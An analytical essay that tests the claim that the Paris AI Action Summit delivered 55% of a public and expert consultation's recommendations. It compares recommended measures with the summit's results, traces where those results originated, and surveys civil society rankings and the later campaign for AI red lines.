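The 55% figure would fit a scoring system that gave quarter marks for partial delivery, since 8.25 out of 15 deliverables is exactly 55%. Counting only whole deliverables can't produce it, because eight would be 53% and nine would be 60%. Half marks can't either, because 8.5 would be 57%.

Quite different assessments could also have produced the headline figure of 55%. The Future Society could have counted 11 recommendations out of 20, or six out of 11, which rounds to 55%. It could have pooled the experts' 15 deliverables with the citizens' 15 popular ideas and given half marks, for a score of 16.5 out of 30. Or it may have rounded 53% to the nearest five percentage points.

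The table provides a rough independent check of 11 specific measures that The Future Society and OpenMined named when describing the recommendations. It compares them with the four successes and the text of the summit declaration.

| Recommended measure | Nearest result at the summit | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific cooperation on AI risks | International AI Safety Report; renewed support for a United Nations scientific panel | Close |
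| GreenAI Leaderboard | AI Energy Score | Close |
| AI Commons | Current AI | Partial |
| Task force on labour disruption | Network of observatories | Partial |
| Global auditing standards | Audit appears in a list of projects that the public interest initiative will support | Mention only |
| Education initiative | Education appears as a subject for the observatories | Mention only |
| Inclusion of civil society and the Global South | Signatories recognise the need for inclusive dialogue | Mention only |
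| Risk thresholds | Nothing in the declaration | None |
| Report card on company commitments | Signatories "note" earlier voluntary commitments | None |
| Joint testing by safety institutes | Nothing in the declaration | None |
| Mandatory efficiency standards | Nothing binding | None |

If only close matches count, the summit delivered two of the 11 listed deliverables, or 18%. Giving partial matches half credit raises the figure to 27%, and giving them full credit raises it to 36%. Counting every mention as a success raises it to 64%. The remaining deliverables could raise or lower these figures, but the score for this list reaches 55% only with substantial credit for mentions.

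Any such percentage also gives every recommendation equal weight. A public ranking of energy use counts as much as an agreed point at which companies must stop developing a model, although the second would have been a far bigger change.

### What governments signed

The summit declaration is a fairly good guide to what governments as a group were willing to support. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

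Two of the four main successes appear in the declaration that governments agreed: the network of observatories and a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* identifies as Current AI. The safety report and the AI Energy Score do not appear, though the signatories welcomed a separate observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

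On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. This was less than those summits had led people to expect. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, with proposals to discuss before the Paris summit. Sixteen AI developers also promised to publish frameworks for severe risks by then, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. After the deadline passed on 10 February, a civil society group released a tracker of the companies' promises, which was roughly the report card the experts had proposed but had no government backing.

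Governments were already due to finish work in Paris on the risk thresholds and checks on company promises that the consultation called for, but they left both out. Most of the leading companies that thresholds would have bound were American, so even a firm agreement would have had limited reach without the United States.

The text of the summit statement was largely settled before the leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains an earlier draft that opens in almost the same words as the final version, with "XX" in place of the number of countries.

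### Who started what, and when

A recommendation can match a result without having caused it. If the consultation caused a result, something should have changed after the findings reached the envoys in December 2024, or at least after the first contributions came in that autumn. Each of the four successes originated before then.

The safety report is the clearest example of work that began before the consultation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, traces the report to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, ten months before the consultation opened. The scientists writing it published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025. At most, the consultation could have supported the report's continuation.

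Current AI came out of the contact group on public interest AI, which started in June 2024 with the task of building a shared platform. Its basic purpose was in place before anyone voted on Make.org, and a foundation that opens with €400 million has normally spent more than two months looking for donors. The group could still have read expert submissions while it was settling the details.

The AI Action Summit press kit describes the network of observatories as a project of the summit's own team on the future of work, which was connecting existing international, national and private bodies. That contact group had also been meeting since the summer.

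The Energy Score began outside the summit. In August 2024, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and several colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI models should carry energy ratings, as light bulbs do. Hugging Face then helped create the score. The consultation opened a month after the article, so an expert who proposed a GreenAI Leaderboard may have been recommending an idea already in circulation.

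The summit's plans may even have influenced the consultation. Many members of the contact groups came from universities and non-governmental organisations, where the consultation also looked for experts, so some contributors probably knew what the groups were planning. Recommending a project that is about to happen is a reasonable way to support it, but it makes the later match between the recommendations and the summit's results much less impressive.

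The consultation may still have had a smaller effect. An envoy defending a project's budget in January could have cited the citizens and experts who wanted something similar. Such help would leave few traces unless the envoy mentioned it.

The French organisers rarely mentioned the consultation. It appears once in the French Presidency's press kit, and Anne Bouverot did not mention it when she announced the foundation at the Assemblée nationale hearing on 5 February. The other two speakers at that round table came from Google France and the foreign ministry, so nobody represented civil society. The consultation does not appear in the summit's declaration.

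The CESE programme for the debate two days later listed the presentation of the consultation's results after the opening speeches, including one by the minister, Clara Chappaz. Her presence shows that the government took some interest in public participation, but not that the consultation led to a policy.

Partnership on AI, which had a representative on the summit's steering committee, reports that its guidelines informed the pledge on work, including the part on people who label and prepare data for AI. It is also describing its own influence, but it names a specific text and specific guidelines that an outsider can compare. The consultation's organisers have no equally specific example for any of the four successes.

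### How others judged the summit

Many outside observers were harsher than The Future Society. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports "extreme disappointment" among civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after the Bletchley Park summit. The groups objected that leaders were talking about accelerating progress when AI had become much more capable, and so more dangerous, since then. RUSI also criticises the summit in Paris for "boosterism".

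Others thought the public interest had lost out to business. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* saw value in the summit's original aim of a public vision for AI. Kak and Myers West, who attended as delegates, feared that talk of an arms race would push that vision aside in favour of "narrow industry interests". They thought companies and governments were setting the terms in private, outside the summit. Schoemaker's *Where Are All The People?* reports that many observers found the event more like a trade fair for French AI. Some participants in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) regretted that the summit had missed a chance to address global inequality.

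Some verdicts were favourable. An analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, calls the summit a success because it moved the discussion from safety towards innovation and the public good. Interviewees in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* broadly agreed that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, though some worried about a push towards deregulation. Computer Weekly also reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called Current AI "an important contribution" to spreading AI skills and resources.

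The two sides mostly agree about what happened. The summit gave more attention to public interest uses and less to the dangers of advanced AI, and people judged it by whichever they cared about more. The February 2025 assessment is consistent with this. Its successes include funding, information and research, while closing most of the gaps would have required governments or companies to accept limits or share power, a difference that averaging the two would hide.

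### What civil society wanted next

The follow-up survey by Jeanmaire and colleagues, published on 2 April 2025, suggests how civil society organisations would have weighted the results. It began at the side event on 11 February, where 61 participants used a polling tool to name gaps in AI governance and suggest ways to fill them. The researchers condensed the suggestions into 15 priorities, then merged them into ten. The organisations ranked these anonymously between 15 and 25 February.

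Binding red lines and mandatory audits came top. The rest followed in this order:

| Rank | Measure | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| 5 | A strong role for civil society, including from the Global South | 4.73 |
| 6 | Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
| 7 | Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
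| 8 | Large projects using AI for health, climate and education | 3.77 |
| 9 | Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| 10 | Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

The successes in the February 2025 assessment roughly match the measures that the organisations ranked seventh, eighth and ninth. The top two, red lines and audits, correspond to the assessment's gaps on thresholds and accountability. The summit may have delivered what these organisations cared about least, although they were ranking what was most urgent after the summit, and some may have ranked measures low because they were already under way.

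An organisation that ranks all ten measures gives them 55 points in total, but the published averages add up to about 49, so some respondents must have left measures unranked. The six-point gap is the same as if every organisation had skipped its bottom three. A low average can therefore mean that many organisations ranked a measure last or that many did not rank it at all, which weakens the consultation report's claim that every measure had "meaningful support".

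A broader sample of civil society would be unlikely to rank energy ratings above binding limits, but it could easily change the order in the middle of the table.

### New Delhi and the campaign for red lines

Jeanmaire and colleagues hoped that the next summit, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026, would set up working groups on red lines and risk thresholds and check whether companies had kept their promises. In the same month, The Future Society took part in an expert workshop on how to get enforceable limits, which suggests that they were still some way off. Companies could still weaken their own thresholds, as several had done by July.

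The Future Society kept pressing for such limits. It co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 70 organisations signed. It lists three areas of work on international coordination, starting with building consensus on red lines. The other two are a common system for reporting AI incidents across borders and helping governments, mainly those of middle powers, adopt rules for powerful AI systems.
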